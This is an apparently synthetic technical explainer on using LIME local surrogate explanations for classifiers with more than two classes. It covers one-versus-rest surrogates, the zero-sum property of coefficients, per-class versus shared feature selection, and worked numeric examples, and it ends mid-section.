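# Local surrogate explanations for classifiers with more than two classes

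## How a local surrogate explains a prediction, and why two classes are a special case

A local surrogate explanation describes why a machine-learning model made a single prediction. An analyst makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a much simpler model, usually a short weighted sum, to those outputs. This simpler model is the local surrogate, and its weights are the explanation. For instance, a large positive weight on a word in an email means that the word raised the model's score for "spam". The procedure uses only inputs and outputs, so the analyst does not need to know how the original model works internally.

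Most of these explanations concern classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes and usually assign each class a probability. When there are two classes, one signed number per feature is enough. With three or more, a feature can make a class more likely relative to one class and less likely relative to another, so "the importance of this feature" has several conflicting definitions.

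The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In their opening example, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can then compare that list with what she knows. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original by January 2025. They also list applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

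### The LIME procedure

LIME first converts the input into interpretable features, because a classifier may process a text as long lists of numbers and an image as a grid of colour values, which people can't easily read. Each feature has the value 1 if present and 0 if removed. In a text, the features are the distinct words. In an image, they are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar colour. In a table, LIME splits each continuous column into ranges, gives the range that contains the explained value a 1, and merges all the other ranges into 0 (Sokol and Flach, 2025, *LIMETREE*). The explained input always becomes a row of ones.

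LIME next makes altered copies of the input. For each copy, it switches off a random subset of the features and rebuilds a real input from the rest, because the black box cannot take a row of zeros and ones as input. In a text, it deletes every occurrence of the chosen words. In an image, it paints over the chosen superpixels, by default with each one's mean colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that this default hardly changes a patch that was already nearly uniform, so the patch's coefficient may be near zero even if the classifier relies on it. By default, the software makes 1,000 copies of an image and 5,000 of a text or a table row.

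The black box then returns a number for every copy, normally the probability of one chosen class, because a bare class label gives a regression little information. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) stress in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that LIME therefore runs a regression even when the task is classification. With two classes, it hardly matters which class the analyst chooses.

Copies that stay close to the original should count for more than copies that have lost most of their features, so LIME gives each copy a proximity weight

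$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance between the explained input $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off. Under the default settings for images that Garreau and Mardaoui spell out, a copy that keeps half of its superpixels has a weight of about 0.50, and a copy that keeps a quarter of them about 0.14.

The last step is the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of $x$ as the solution of

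$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

with the weighted squared loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the black box's output for the chosen class, $G$ is the set of candidate surrogates, $z'$ is the row of zeros and ones that represents the copy $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity. The loss is small when the surrogate $g$ reproduces the black box's outputs on the copies, especially the nearby ones. For most of the paper, $G$ contains only linear models, $g(z')=w\cdot z'$, and $\Omega$ is infinite when more than $K$ weights are nonzero, so a reader sees at most $K$ features, which a selection step picks.

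Unlike this formula, the released software fits by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients, and adds an intercept, a constant term that belongs to no feature. The penalty makes little difference in practice because there are thousands of copies and only a few dozen distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau set it to zero in their analysis and still describe the software's behaviour well. The intercept matters a good deal for the two-class case.

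The surrogate produces a list of features, each with a signed coefficient that serves as its attribution. The README of the LIME software gives an example with a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "christian". The classifier gives one post a probability of 0.58 for atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11 toward that class. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.33 (the README prints 0.31, a subtraction error). The accuracy of this forecast depends on the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs on the altered copies. According to the LIME documentation, the values returned by the fitting routine include an R² score, which is the share of the variation in those outputs that the surrogate captures.

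Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's attributions on models they could inspect. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one prediction, working with book and DVD reviews, and checked how many of those features LIME recovered. It recovered more than 90% on both datasets, which is decent evidence that LIME finds the features that matter. The result is weaker evidence about signs across several classes, because the reviews had only two classes, positive and negative.

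Later theoretical work showed that the sign of a coefficient can depend on the kernel width, regardless of the number of classes. When Mardaoui and Garreau varied the width for one document, the coefficient of the word "came" went from negative at about 0.1 to positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found the same sign changes for tabular data and suggest large widths as the safer practice. As the width grows, the weight of every copy approaches 1, so in the limit the kernel has no effect.

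### Raw scores and softmax

Many classifiers do not compute probabilities directly. A neural network, for example, usually computes one raw score per class, also called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_K}} .$$

Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. The division also makes each probability depend on every class's score, since all the scores appear in the denominator. As a result, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, a class's raw score can go up while its probability goes down, if the scores of other classes go up faster.

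With two classes, 0 and 1, the formula shrinks to

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_0)}} .$$

With two classes, the probability of class 1, $p_1$, depends only on the difference $s_1-s_0$ and always increases with it. Zhang and colleagues say this is why practitioners can read two-class additive models directly from a chart. In their example, a curve for the risk of dying from pneumonia rises slowly with age from 50 to 67 and quickly from 67 to 90, and the predicted probability rises with it.

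### Two classes: one signed list

The same economy carries over to the surrogate. Take a two-class classifier and an input with two interpretable features, x1 and x2. There are only four possible copies, the unaltered input included, so the fit can use all of them, with equal weight. Suppose the classifier returns these probabilities:

| (x1, x2) | p(1) | p(0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
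| (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For a layout like this, a feature's least-squares coefficient is the average output over the copies that contain it minus the average over the copies that lack it. (Garreau and Mardaoui derive an equivalent rule for the image version, for any number of superpixels, in the limit of a very wide kernel.) For class 1, the coefficient is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 for x1 and 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 for x2, and the intercept is 0.35. The surrogate's four predictions are 0.85, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.35. Each is off by 0.05, which gives an R² of about 0.94.

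Fitting the surrogate to class 0 on the same copies gives a coefficient of 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10 for x1, a coefficient of 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 for x2, and an intercept of 0.65. Both attributions are the same size as before but have the opposite sign.

This happens for every two-class classifier. Since p(0) = 1 − p(1), take any surrogate for class 1 with intercept $b$ and coefficients $w$, and build from it a surrogate for class 0 with intercept $1-b$ and coefficients $-w$. On every copy the new surrogate's error is

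$$(1-p_1)-(1-b-w\cdot z')=-(p_1-b-w\cdot z'),$$

which is the old error with its sign reversed. The squares are equal, so the weighted losses are equal too, whatever the proximity weights, and the best surrogate for one class is the mirror image of the best surrogate for the other. A ridge penalty on the coefficients changes nothing, because $w$ and $-w$ have the same size.

The mirror identity follows from a more general result. Mardaoui and Garreau prove for text, and Garreau and Mardaoui for images, that with a fixed set of features and very many copies, LIME's explanations are linear in the model, so the explanation of $f+g$ is the explanation of $f$ plus the explanation of $g$. Since p(0) is the constant 1 minus p(1), and a constant output gives every feature a coefficient of zero and leaves only an intercept, each feature's coefficients for p(0) and p(1) are equal in size and opposite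 in sign.

That argument depends on the surrogate having an intercept. The 2016 formula $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ has none, and fitting it as printed to the table above gives x1 a weight of +0.33 for both classes. Without an intercept, the surrogate must predict zero for the copy with every feature removed, so the feature weights have to account for the general level of the probabilities in both classes. The software avoids this problem.

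So with two classes, one list is enough to explain both. Ribeiro and colleagues use a single bar chart to explain a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with green bars for words that favour "Christianity" and magenta bars for words that favour "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, yet the chart showed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among its main reasons, and these words have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The package's default also assumes that one list is enough, since it explains only the class with index 1.

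### What changes with a third class

Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, describe the difference geometrically. A two-class prediction is essentially a single number, because the second probability is one minus the first. With K classes, the probabilities must still sum to one, so K − 1 of them are free to vary. The possible predictions form a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

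On a segment, a feature can move the prediction in only two directions, which a plus or minus sign can distinguish, but on a triangle it can move the prediction in any direction within a plane. A sign then has a meaning only after someone has chosen a direction to measure along, and there are many to choose from. "Towards A" might mean a higher probability for A at the expense of all the other classes together, or a gain for A relative to B, whatever happens to C. Sokol and Flach treat these as different questions, "Why A (as opposed to anything else)?" and "Why A rather than B?". An analyst can also fit raw scores instead of probabilities, or report the whole movement instead of a single sign.

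The original LIME paper specifies in a footnote that LIME explains each class separately, which is one of several options. With two classes this choice is harmless, because the list for one class is the list for the other with its signs reversed. With three classes, A, B and C, reversing the signs in the list for A explains the combined probability of B and C, but not the probability of either class individually.

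### The running example

A classifier small enough to check by hand brings the difficulty out. It has three classes, A, B and C, and two interpretable features, x1 and x2, each either present (1) or removed (0). Its raw scores are

- A: x1 + 3·x2
- B: 2·x1
- C: 0

and the input to explain is (1, 1), with both features present. There the scores are 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99, so the probability of A is 54.60 / 62.99 = 0.867. The same arithmetic fills in the rest of the table.

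| (x1, x2) | Score A | Score B | Score C | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

All four points have equal weight in every fit, so a feature's coefficient is still the average output with the feature present minus the average with it removed, as in the two-class case. Equal weights also eliminate the effect of kernel width, including the sign flips it can cause. Any disagreement between two explanations of this classifier therefore comes from how they treat the classes.

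The second feature is strong evidence for A under any sensible definition. It affects only A's raw score, which it raises by 3. This increases the probability of A from 0.245 to 0.867 when x1 is present and from 0.333 to 0.909 when x1 is absent.

It is unclear whether the first feature, x1, counts for or against A. It adds 1 to A's raw score, which looks like a point in A's favour in the formula for A, but it adds 2 to B's. Putting x1 back into the copy (0, 1) lowers the probability of A from 0.909 to 0.867, raises that of B from 0.045 to 0.117, and lowers that of C from 0.045 to 0.016. When x2 is absent, adding x1 also lowers the probability of A, from 0.333 to 0.245. Yet the classifier predicts A for the input (1, 1), which contains x1.

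## A separate surrogate for each class, one against the rest

LIME explains each class separately, a rule Ribeiro and colleagues give in their footnote. To explain class A, the analyst fits a surrogate to p(A) on the altered copies. To explain class B, she fits another surrogate to p(B) on the same copies, with the rest of the procedure unchanged.

Each of these surrogates treats the problem as if it had two classes, the chosen one and everything else, so *LIMETREE* describes a surrogate for A as implicitly one-versus-rest. The fit does not use how B and C split the remaining probability.

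### The guitar photograph

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the rule with a photograph classified by Inception, an image classifier from Google. Its three most probable classes were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). They explained each class separately, using at most ten superpixels, and for each one showed only the superpixels with a positive weight, on a grey background. They judged the selected regions "quite natural to humans", even though Inception had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one, an error they attributed to the fretboard.

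A one-versus-rest explanation is not enough to establish that the fretboard is why Inception picked the wrong kind of guitar, though it may well be. A positive weight for "electric guitar" means that a superpixel raised the probability of that class and lowered the combined probability of all the others. If the fretboard lowered the probability of "Labrador" and raised both kinds of guitar equally, it would explain why Inception recognised a guitar but not why it picked the wrong kind. To tell whether the fretboard favoured electric over acoustic, a reader would also need the size and sign of its weight for "acoustic guitar", and the published pictures leave out negative weights.

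### Coefficients for the running example

In the running example the three fits are small enough to do by hand. For A and x1, the average probability is 0.5558 over the two copies that contain x1 and 0.6214 over the two that lack it, so the coefficient is −0.0656. The other coefficients come from the same subtraction:

| Surrogate for | Intercept | x1 | x2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.322 | −0.066 | +0.599 | 0.999 |
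| p(B) | 0.398 | +0.202 | −0.418 | 0.927 |
| p(C) | 0.280 | −0.136 | −0.181 | 0.818 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | |

Under this definition, x1 counts slightly against A and clearly for B. The classifier predicts A because of x2, despite x1.

In the row for C, both coefficients are negative, even though C's raw score is 0 on every copy and so depends on neither feature. This happens because x1 and x2 raise the scores of A and B, which makes the softmax denominator larger and C's share smaller. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that a feature the explained function does not use gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. That result doesn't apply here because the explained function is C's probability, which depends on both features. So x1 lowers the probability of C, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier uses x1 as evidence against C.

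The surrogates also differ in how well they fit. A's surrogate reproduces the four probabilities almost perfectly, while C's is off by about 0.05 on every copy. For the explained input, C's surrogate predicts 0.280 − 0.136 − 0.181, or about −0.04, which is not a possible probability. *LIMETREE* warns that such out-of-range predictions can confuse readers. An analyst who reports several classes should report an R² for each, since a good fit for the predicted class does not guarantee a good fit for the others.

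### Choosing the classes in software

The LIME Python package has two options for choosing which classes to explain. According to its documentation, `labels` takes a list of class numbers, while `top_labels` takes a number K and selects the K classes with the highest predicted probabilities. If the user sets `top_labels`, the software ignores `labels`. The default is the top five classes for images and only class 1 for text and tables.

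That last default can mislead users when there are more than two classes. Python counts from zero, so if the running example lists its classes as A, B, C, class 1 is B. A user who accepts the defaults therefore gets the explanation for B, +0.202 for x1 and −0.418 for x2, even though the classifier predicts A. If she reads these values as explaining the prediction, she gets both signs wrong.

Setting `top_labels=1` makes the software explain A instead. The function that returns the list, `as_list`, also defaults to class 1, so the user must request class 0. If she forgets, the software has no explanation for B and raises an error, which is much better than returning a plausible list for the wrong class.

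The R version has no default class. For a classifier, the user must either name the classes with `labels` or request the most probable ones with `n_labels` (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2025, *Package {lime}*). Both options should work the same way in the current release, 0.5.5, since R Observatory lists only a dependency change for it. As in Python, the surrogate for a classifier predicts the probability of the chosen class (Pedersen and Benesty, *Understanding lime*). The R output's columns include the explained class, its predicted probability and the surrogate's R² (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2022, *Package 'lime'*), which makes it easy to compare fidelity across classes.

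Users often see an explanation for only one class, even when the software could show more. The R manual's main example explains a classifier of three iris species and sets `n_labels = 1`. The manual also describes a heatmap of every combination of case, class and feature, which is better for comparing classes. DIANNA is a Python library that wraps LIME and other explanation methods. Its *Source code for lime_tabular* sets `top_labels` to a very large number so that every class gets an explanation.

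### Why each feature's coefficients add up to zero

In the table above, the three coefficients of x1 add up to zero, and so do those of x2. This zero-sum property holds for any classifier whose outputs are probabilities, under conditions that are clear from the derivation.

Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row per altered copy, containing a 1 for the intercept followed by the zeros and ones of the interpretable features. Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of proximity weights, and let $y_k$ be the column of probabilities that the black box assigns to class $k$ on those copies. Weighted ridge regression then has the solution

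$$\hat\beta_k=(Z^\top W Z+\lambda D)^{-1}Z^\top W\,y_k ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $D$ is the identity matrix with its first diagonal entry set to zero, so that the penalty leaves the intercept alone. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives weighted least squares.

The only part of this formula that depends on the class is $y_k$. Write $M$ for everything in front of it. Adding up the solutions for all K classes gives

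$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\beta_k=M\sum_{k=1}^{K}y_k=M\,\mathbf 1 ,$$

because the probabilities on each copy add up to one. The right-hand side is the surrogate that the same procedure would fit to a target equal to 1 on every copy. An intercept of 1 and slopes of zero fit that target with no error and no penalty, and no other solution does as well (as long as the inverse exists). So the K intercepts add up to 1, and for each feature the K slopes add up to 0. With K = 2, this is the mirror image from the two-class case.

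The zero-sum property is closely related to the additivity of explanations, which holds for text and images. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves additivity for tables, assuming no penalty and a very large number of copies, and describes it as approximate in practice. In an experiment with two kernel functions, the explanations added up as predicted, apart from sampling noise. The zero-sum property is exact even with four copies and a heavy penalty, because all the classes share one sample. In the running example, a ridge penalty of 1 halves every slope, and the coefficients of x1 become −0.033, +0.101 and −0.068, which still add up to zero.

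The derivation needs all of the following:

- **The same copies and proximity weights for every class.** One call to the Python software meets this condition, since it generates the copies once and fits all the requested classes to them. If the user makes a separate call for each class, the software draws new copies each time unless she fixes the random seed, and the sums are only roughly zero.
- **An intercept that the penalty does not shrink.** The ridge regression in scikit-learn, which LIME uses by default, meets this condition. If a penalty of 1 applied to the intercept too, the coefficients of each feature in the running example would add up to 1/6. With no intercept at all, as in the formula printed in 2016, they would add up to 2/3.
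- **The same penalty for every class.** If the analyst applies a penalty of 1 to A's surrogate and none to the others, A's coefficient for x2 falls to 0.300, and the sum for x2 becomes −0.300.
- **The same features in every surrogate.** Selecting features separately for each class usually breaks the zero sum.
- **A surrogate for every class.** Leaving out even an improbable class can make a large difference to the sum.

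The fitted coefficients must also depend linearly on the target. They do in least squares and ridge regression, but not in the lasso, because it sets different coefficients to exactly zero depending on the target. The Python package accepts other regression methods in place of ridge, and switching to one can break the zero sum even if nothing else changes.

When the conditions do hold, an analyst can check the lists by adding up each feature's coefficients across the three classes. If a total is not zero, the lists did not all come from one comparable set of fits. One list is also redundant, just as one of the three probabilities is, since she can compute C's coefficients by adding those of A and B and reversing the sign.

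Because a feature's coefficients sum to zero across the classes, any feature with a nonzero coefficient must have a positive coefficient for at least one class and a negative one for at least one other. In a classifier with many classes, some of the negative coefficients in a class's list may therefore be there only because the feature raises the probability of another class.

### Explaining only the most probable classes

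For a classifier with hundreds of classes, few analysts will want hundreds of lists, so they explain the top few. The coefficients of those classes no longer add up to zero. For a feature $j$ and a set $S$ of explained classes, with $w_{kj}$ for the coefficient of feature $j$ in the surrogate for class $k$,

$$\sum_{k\in S}w_{kj}=-\sum_{k\notin S}w_{kj}.$$

In the running example, the two most probable classes for the input are A and B. Their coefficients add up to +0.136 for x1 and +0.181 for x2. C's missing coefficients are the negatives of these sums, −0.136 and −0.181.

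An improbable class can still leave a large gap. C has a probability of only 0.016 for the explained input, yet it leaves a gap more than eight times as large for x1. This is because the coefficients depend on the altered copies, and C's probability rises to 0.333 on the copy with both features removed. `top_labels` ranks the classes by their probabilities for the original input, so it can leave out a class that becomes much more probable when some features are removed.

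In the guitar photograph, the three explained classes had a combined probability of 0.77, and all the others shared 0.23. The three classes' weights for a superpixel therefore need not sum to zero, even if the surrogates had used the same superpixels. A superpixel can have positive weights for both guitars and for "Labrador" without contradiction, since the added probability may have come from classes outside the top three.

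To account for the missing coefficients, the analyst can add up the probabilities of all the remaining classes on each copy and fit one more surrogate to the total. By the derivation above, this surrogate's coefficients are exactly the sums of the missing ones. Fitting it requires no further calls to the black box, because the classifier has already returned every class's probability for every copy.

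### Reading one class's list

A coefficient in a one-versus-rest surrogate is an average change in the probability of one class when a feature is added. In the running example, which includes every combination of features with equal weight, the average covers all combinations of the other features. Adding x1 raises p(B) by 0.072 when x2 is present and by 0.332 when x2 is absent, so the coefficient of x1 is the average of the two, 0.202. Removing x1 from the explained input, where x2 is present, lowers p(B) by only 0.072.

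For tables, the change has a slightly different meaning, because "removing" a feature replaces its value with one from another range. When the kernel is very wide, the formula in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* amounts to

$$w_j=\mathbb E[\,p_k\mid \text{same range}\,]-\mathbb E[\,p_k\mid \text{another range}\,],$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the explained class. The software divides each column into four ranges by default, so a coefficient compares the range that contains the explained value with the average of the other three. It also samples the columns independently of one another, even if they are strongly correlated in the data, so the averages can include combinations that rarely occur in reality.

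The coefficients in A's surrogate don't show which other class gained. Suppose the classifier's formulas for B and C were swapped, so that x1 added 2 to C's raw score and nothing to B's. The probability of A would stay the same on all four copies, so A's surrogate would be identical, with −0.066 for x1. But x1 would now favour C, with a coefficient of +0.202 in C's surrogate, and count against B, which is the reverse of its effect in the original classifier.

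A's surrogate alone also can't always show whether the classifier still predicts A after a feature is removed. *LIMETREE* raises this problem for probabilities of 0.5 or less. Suppose the surrogate correctly predicts p(A) = 0.40 for an altered copy. The classifier still predicts A if the full probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but it predicts B if they are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05.

With K classes, a class whose probability is below 1/K cannot be the top class, because the others then average more than 1/K and at least one of them must have a higher probability. A class's probability alone therefore leaves its rank uncertain only between 1/K and one half. That range runs from one third to one half with three classes, and from 0.01 to 0.5 with 100 classes. "Electric guitar" was the top class with 0.32, but a class with the same probability would come second if another class had 0.60.

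Some of the evidence in LIME's favour comes from an experiment with only two classes. Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and a simulated user rejected a prediction if the surrogate's own prediction changed after the user discounted those features. The user's judgements agreed well with the black box's actual behaviour. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100 across four kinds of classifier and the same book and DVD reviews as before. The user needed only one surrogate, whose prediction changed if its forecast crossed 0.5. With three or more classes, the user would need a surrogate for every plausible rival class and would have to compare their forecasts.

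In the running example, comparing the surrogates' predictions identifies the winning class when x2 is removed. A's surrogate predicts 0.256, which is below one third, so A must lose, but this prediction alone doesn't show which class wins. The surrogates for B and C predict 0.600 and 0.144, and B does win. If x1 is removed as well, the predictions for A, B and C are 0.322, 0.398 and 0.280, which again puts B first, but the classifier gives all three classes 0.333. Fitting a surrogate for every class lets us compare them, but when the predictions are close, the comparison is only as reliable as the least faithful surrogate involved.

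### The case for separate surrogates

Much of the criticism applies to reading one list on its own, and the method has advantages when the analyst fits every class. It is simple because each fit is an ordinary LIME explanation, so the theory and diagnostics developed for a single output apply unchanged. Explaining more classes also takes little extra computation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the running time depends on the number of copies and on how long the black box takes to process them, and in 2016 they needed about ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction. Each additional class reuses those outputs and adds only a small regression.

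The coefficients are also in units of probability, which users already see. Someone who sees a classifier display "A: 87%" can readily understand the statement "x2 raises the probability of A by about 60 percentage points on average". They can check it by removing x2 from some inputs and rerunning the classifier, without knowing what a raw score is.

*LIMETREE* argues that a reader has to interpret each explanation in isolation, and that separate surrogates can contradict one another. This is a serious concern for regression trees, since each tree may split on different features. It is less serious for linear surrogates that meet the zero-sum conditions, because their forecasts add up to one on every copy, even when an individual forecast falls below zero. Together they describe a single consistent, if imperfect, division of the probability.

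Two of these surrogates can also be combined to compare their classes directly, which neither does alone. Subtracting B's coefficients from A's gives −0.268 for x1 and +1.017 for x2, exactly the coefficients of a surrogate fitted to p(A) − p(B). The subtraction is valid only if both surrogates contain the same features. These may differ, because by default the Python software limits a text or table explanation to ten features and selects them separately for each class.

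## Choosing features separately for each class or once for all

Selecting a few features separately for each class does no harm when there are only two classes, because the two classes' coefficients differ only in sign and the same features are selected for both. With three classes, the selected features can differ from class to class.

### How LIME picks K features

In this section K is a number of features, as in the limit that Ribeiro and colleagues place on the surrogate, and m is the number of classes. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible set, and an image with 50 superpixels has about ten billion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an approximation that they call K-Lasso. It starts from the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients:

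$$\min_{b,w}\;\frac12\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i-b-w\cdot z_i)^2+\lambda\sum_j |w_j| .$$

Here $z_i$ is the row of zeros and ones for copy $i$, $\pi_i$ is its proximity weight, and $y_i$ is the black box's probability for the chosen class. When $\lambda$ is very large, every coefficient is zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks, features enter the model, usually one at a time, and the resulting sequence of models is the lasso path. K-Lasso follows the path until K features have nonzero coefficients. It then discards the lasso's coefficients, which the penalty has made too small, and refits the model on those K features by ordinary least squares.

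The current software rarely does this unless the user asks for it. The LIME documentation lists `lasso_path` as one of several options. `forward_selection` adds one feature at a time, which is slow when K is large. `highest_weights` fits all the features and keeps those with the largest absolute coefficients. The default, `auto`, uses `forward_selection` for up to six features and `highest_weights` for more. Since the default limit for tables and text is ten, a user who changes nothing gets `highest_weights`. The R version has the same options, plus one that selects features with a decision tree.

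All of these methods run separately for each class. The Python code calls its surrogate-fitting function once for each requested class, and the function selects features using only that class's column of probabilities. The R code has the same structure, and Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty (2022), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, define `n_features` as the number of features "for each explanation", where each class counts as a separate explanation.

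Images are a partial exception. The default limit for an image is 100,000 superpixels, so in practice the software keeps all of them for every class. The function that draws the explanation then shows, by default, only five superpixels with positive weights for the chosen class.

### An example with two features

The running example can't show the problem, because x2 has the largest coefficient for all three classes and every list would keep it. Suppose instead that a classifier has two features, u and v, and that its probabilities follow these formulas exactly:

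| Class | Intercept | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | −0.28 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the input with both features present, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03. As before, the fit uses all four copies with equal weight, so u and v are uncorrelated. Dropping one therefore does not change the coefficient of the other, and all the selection methods in the Python software keep the feature with the largest absolute coefficient. For class A, for example, u enters the lasso path when $\lambda$ falls below 0.30, and v enters when it falls below 0.20.

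With K = 1, the lists for A and B keep u, and the list for C keeps v:

| Surrogate for | Intercept | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | +0.30 | not selected |
| B | 0.425 | −0.28 | not selected |
| C | 0.290 | not selected | −0.25 |
| Sum | 1.115 | +0.02 | −0.25 |

Each list is the best one-feature summary of its class, but together the lists are misleading. They show v as evidence against C but not as evidence for any other class, although any probability C loses must go to the other classes. Most of it goes to A, whose list omits v because its coefficient of +0.20 ranked second to u's.

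The forecasts for the explained input no longer sum to 1 either, since 0.70, 0.145 and 0.04 total 0.885. The lists can also give wrong comparisons between classes. Subtracting C's list from A's gives v a coefficient of +0.25, when the correct difference is +0.45.

### Two kinds of zero

A feature can be missing from a class's list because it has no effect on that class or because it didn't make the top K. C's list omits u, which has almost no effect on C (its coefficient was only −0.02), while A's list omits v, which has an effect of 20 percentage points on A. The software returns only the selected features, so the two omissions look identical. An analyst who combines the lists in one table should fill the gaps with "not selected", because a zero would imply that the feature has no effect.

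The same gaps appear in a published example. *LIMETREE* includes LIME explanations for a photograph that a classifier labels "tennis ball" with a probability of 99.28%, ahead of "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever". The photograph is divided into eight segments, and the explanation for each class lists four of them. Only segments 3 and 8 are in all three lists. Segment 1 has the largest coefficient for "golden retriever", +0.21, but is missing from the other two lists, so a reader can't tell whether it counts against "tennis ball", or by how much.

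Raising K does not always recover a missing feature. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports an experiment in which a random forest was trained on synthetic data from a known decision tree, so the features that matter at each point are known. LIME explained one point from each of the tree's six leaves. It found the three features that the tree uses globally but missed the ones that mattered at the individual leaves. At one leaf, the locally important features were 5, 6 and 7, and LIME found them only when the altered copies came from a range a tenth as wide. It had missed them because of where it sampled. A missing feature may therefore be important close to the input even if it has little effect on the wider set of copies.

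### One selection for all classes

The alternative is to select features once, using all the classes together. The analyst puts the coefficients into a single matrix $B$, with a row for each feature and a column for each class, and penalises whole rows:

$$\min_{b,B}\;\frac12\sum_i \pi_i\,\lVert y_i-b-B^\top z_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j \lVert B_j\rVert_2,\qquad \lVert B_j\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k B_{jk}^2}.$$

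Now $y_i$ contains the probabilities of all m classes on copy $i$, $b$ contains the m intercepts, which carry no penalty, and $B_j$ is the row for feature $j$. Statisticians call this a group lasso or multi-task lasso. The penalty on a row has a sharp corner only where the entire row is zero, so the fit keeps or drops each feature for all classes at once. Penalising each coefficient separately would give the ordinary lasso again, which selects features separately for each class. *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net* (2024) offers both versions, called "grouped" and "ungrouped", for data with several outputs.

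In the example, the row for u has length 0.411 and the row for v has length 0.324. When $\lambda$ is between those values, only u has nonzero coefficients. At $\lambda$ = 0.35, its coefficients are about 0.044, −0.041 and −0.003. These are much too small, so the analyst refits by least squares, as in K-Lasso, and recovers +0.30, −0.28 and −0.02.

These coefficients add up to zero both before and after the refit. After it, this follows from the derivation for separate surrogates, since every class now has the same features. Before it, the group penalty itself guarantees the result, which a projection shows. Take any candidate solution, and write $f_i=b+B^\top z_i$ for its forecasts on copy $i$. The true probabilities $y_i$ lie on the plane of points whose coordinates add up to one. Project every forecast perpendicularly onto that plane, which amounts to subtracting from each row of $B$ its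 own mean and shifting all the intercepts equally until they add up to one. If $\tilde f_i$ and $\tilde B_j$ are the results, Pythagoras gives

$$\lVert y_i-f_i\rVert^2=\lVert y_i-\tilde f_i\rVert^2+\frac{(\sum_k f_{ik}-1)^2}{m},\qquad \lVert B_j\rVert^2=\lVert \tilde B_j\rVert^2+\frac{(\sum_k B_{jk})^2}{m}.$$

The first equation means the projection never makes the fit worse. The second means the projection shortens every row with a nonzero sum, which lowers the penalty. A candidate with a nonzero row sum therefore can't be optimal. All-zero rows stay zero, so the projection does not bring back dropped features.

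The argument fails for the ordinary lasso. For u, separate selection produced a row with +0.30 for A, −0.28 for B and 0 for C. Subtracting the row's mean gives +0.293, −0.287 and −0.007, which sum to zero. But the absolute values now add up to 0.587 instead of 0.580, so the lasso penalty is higher.

### What sharing costs

Shared selection makes the lists comparable, but the list for C loses its most important feature. Because the probabilities in the example are exactly linear, the R² of each option is easy to compute:

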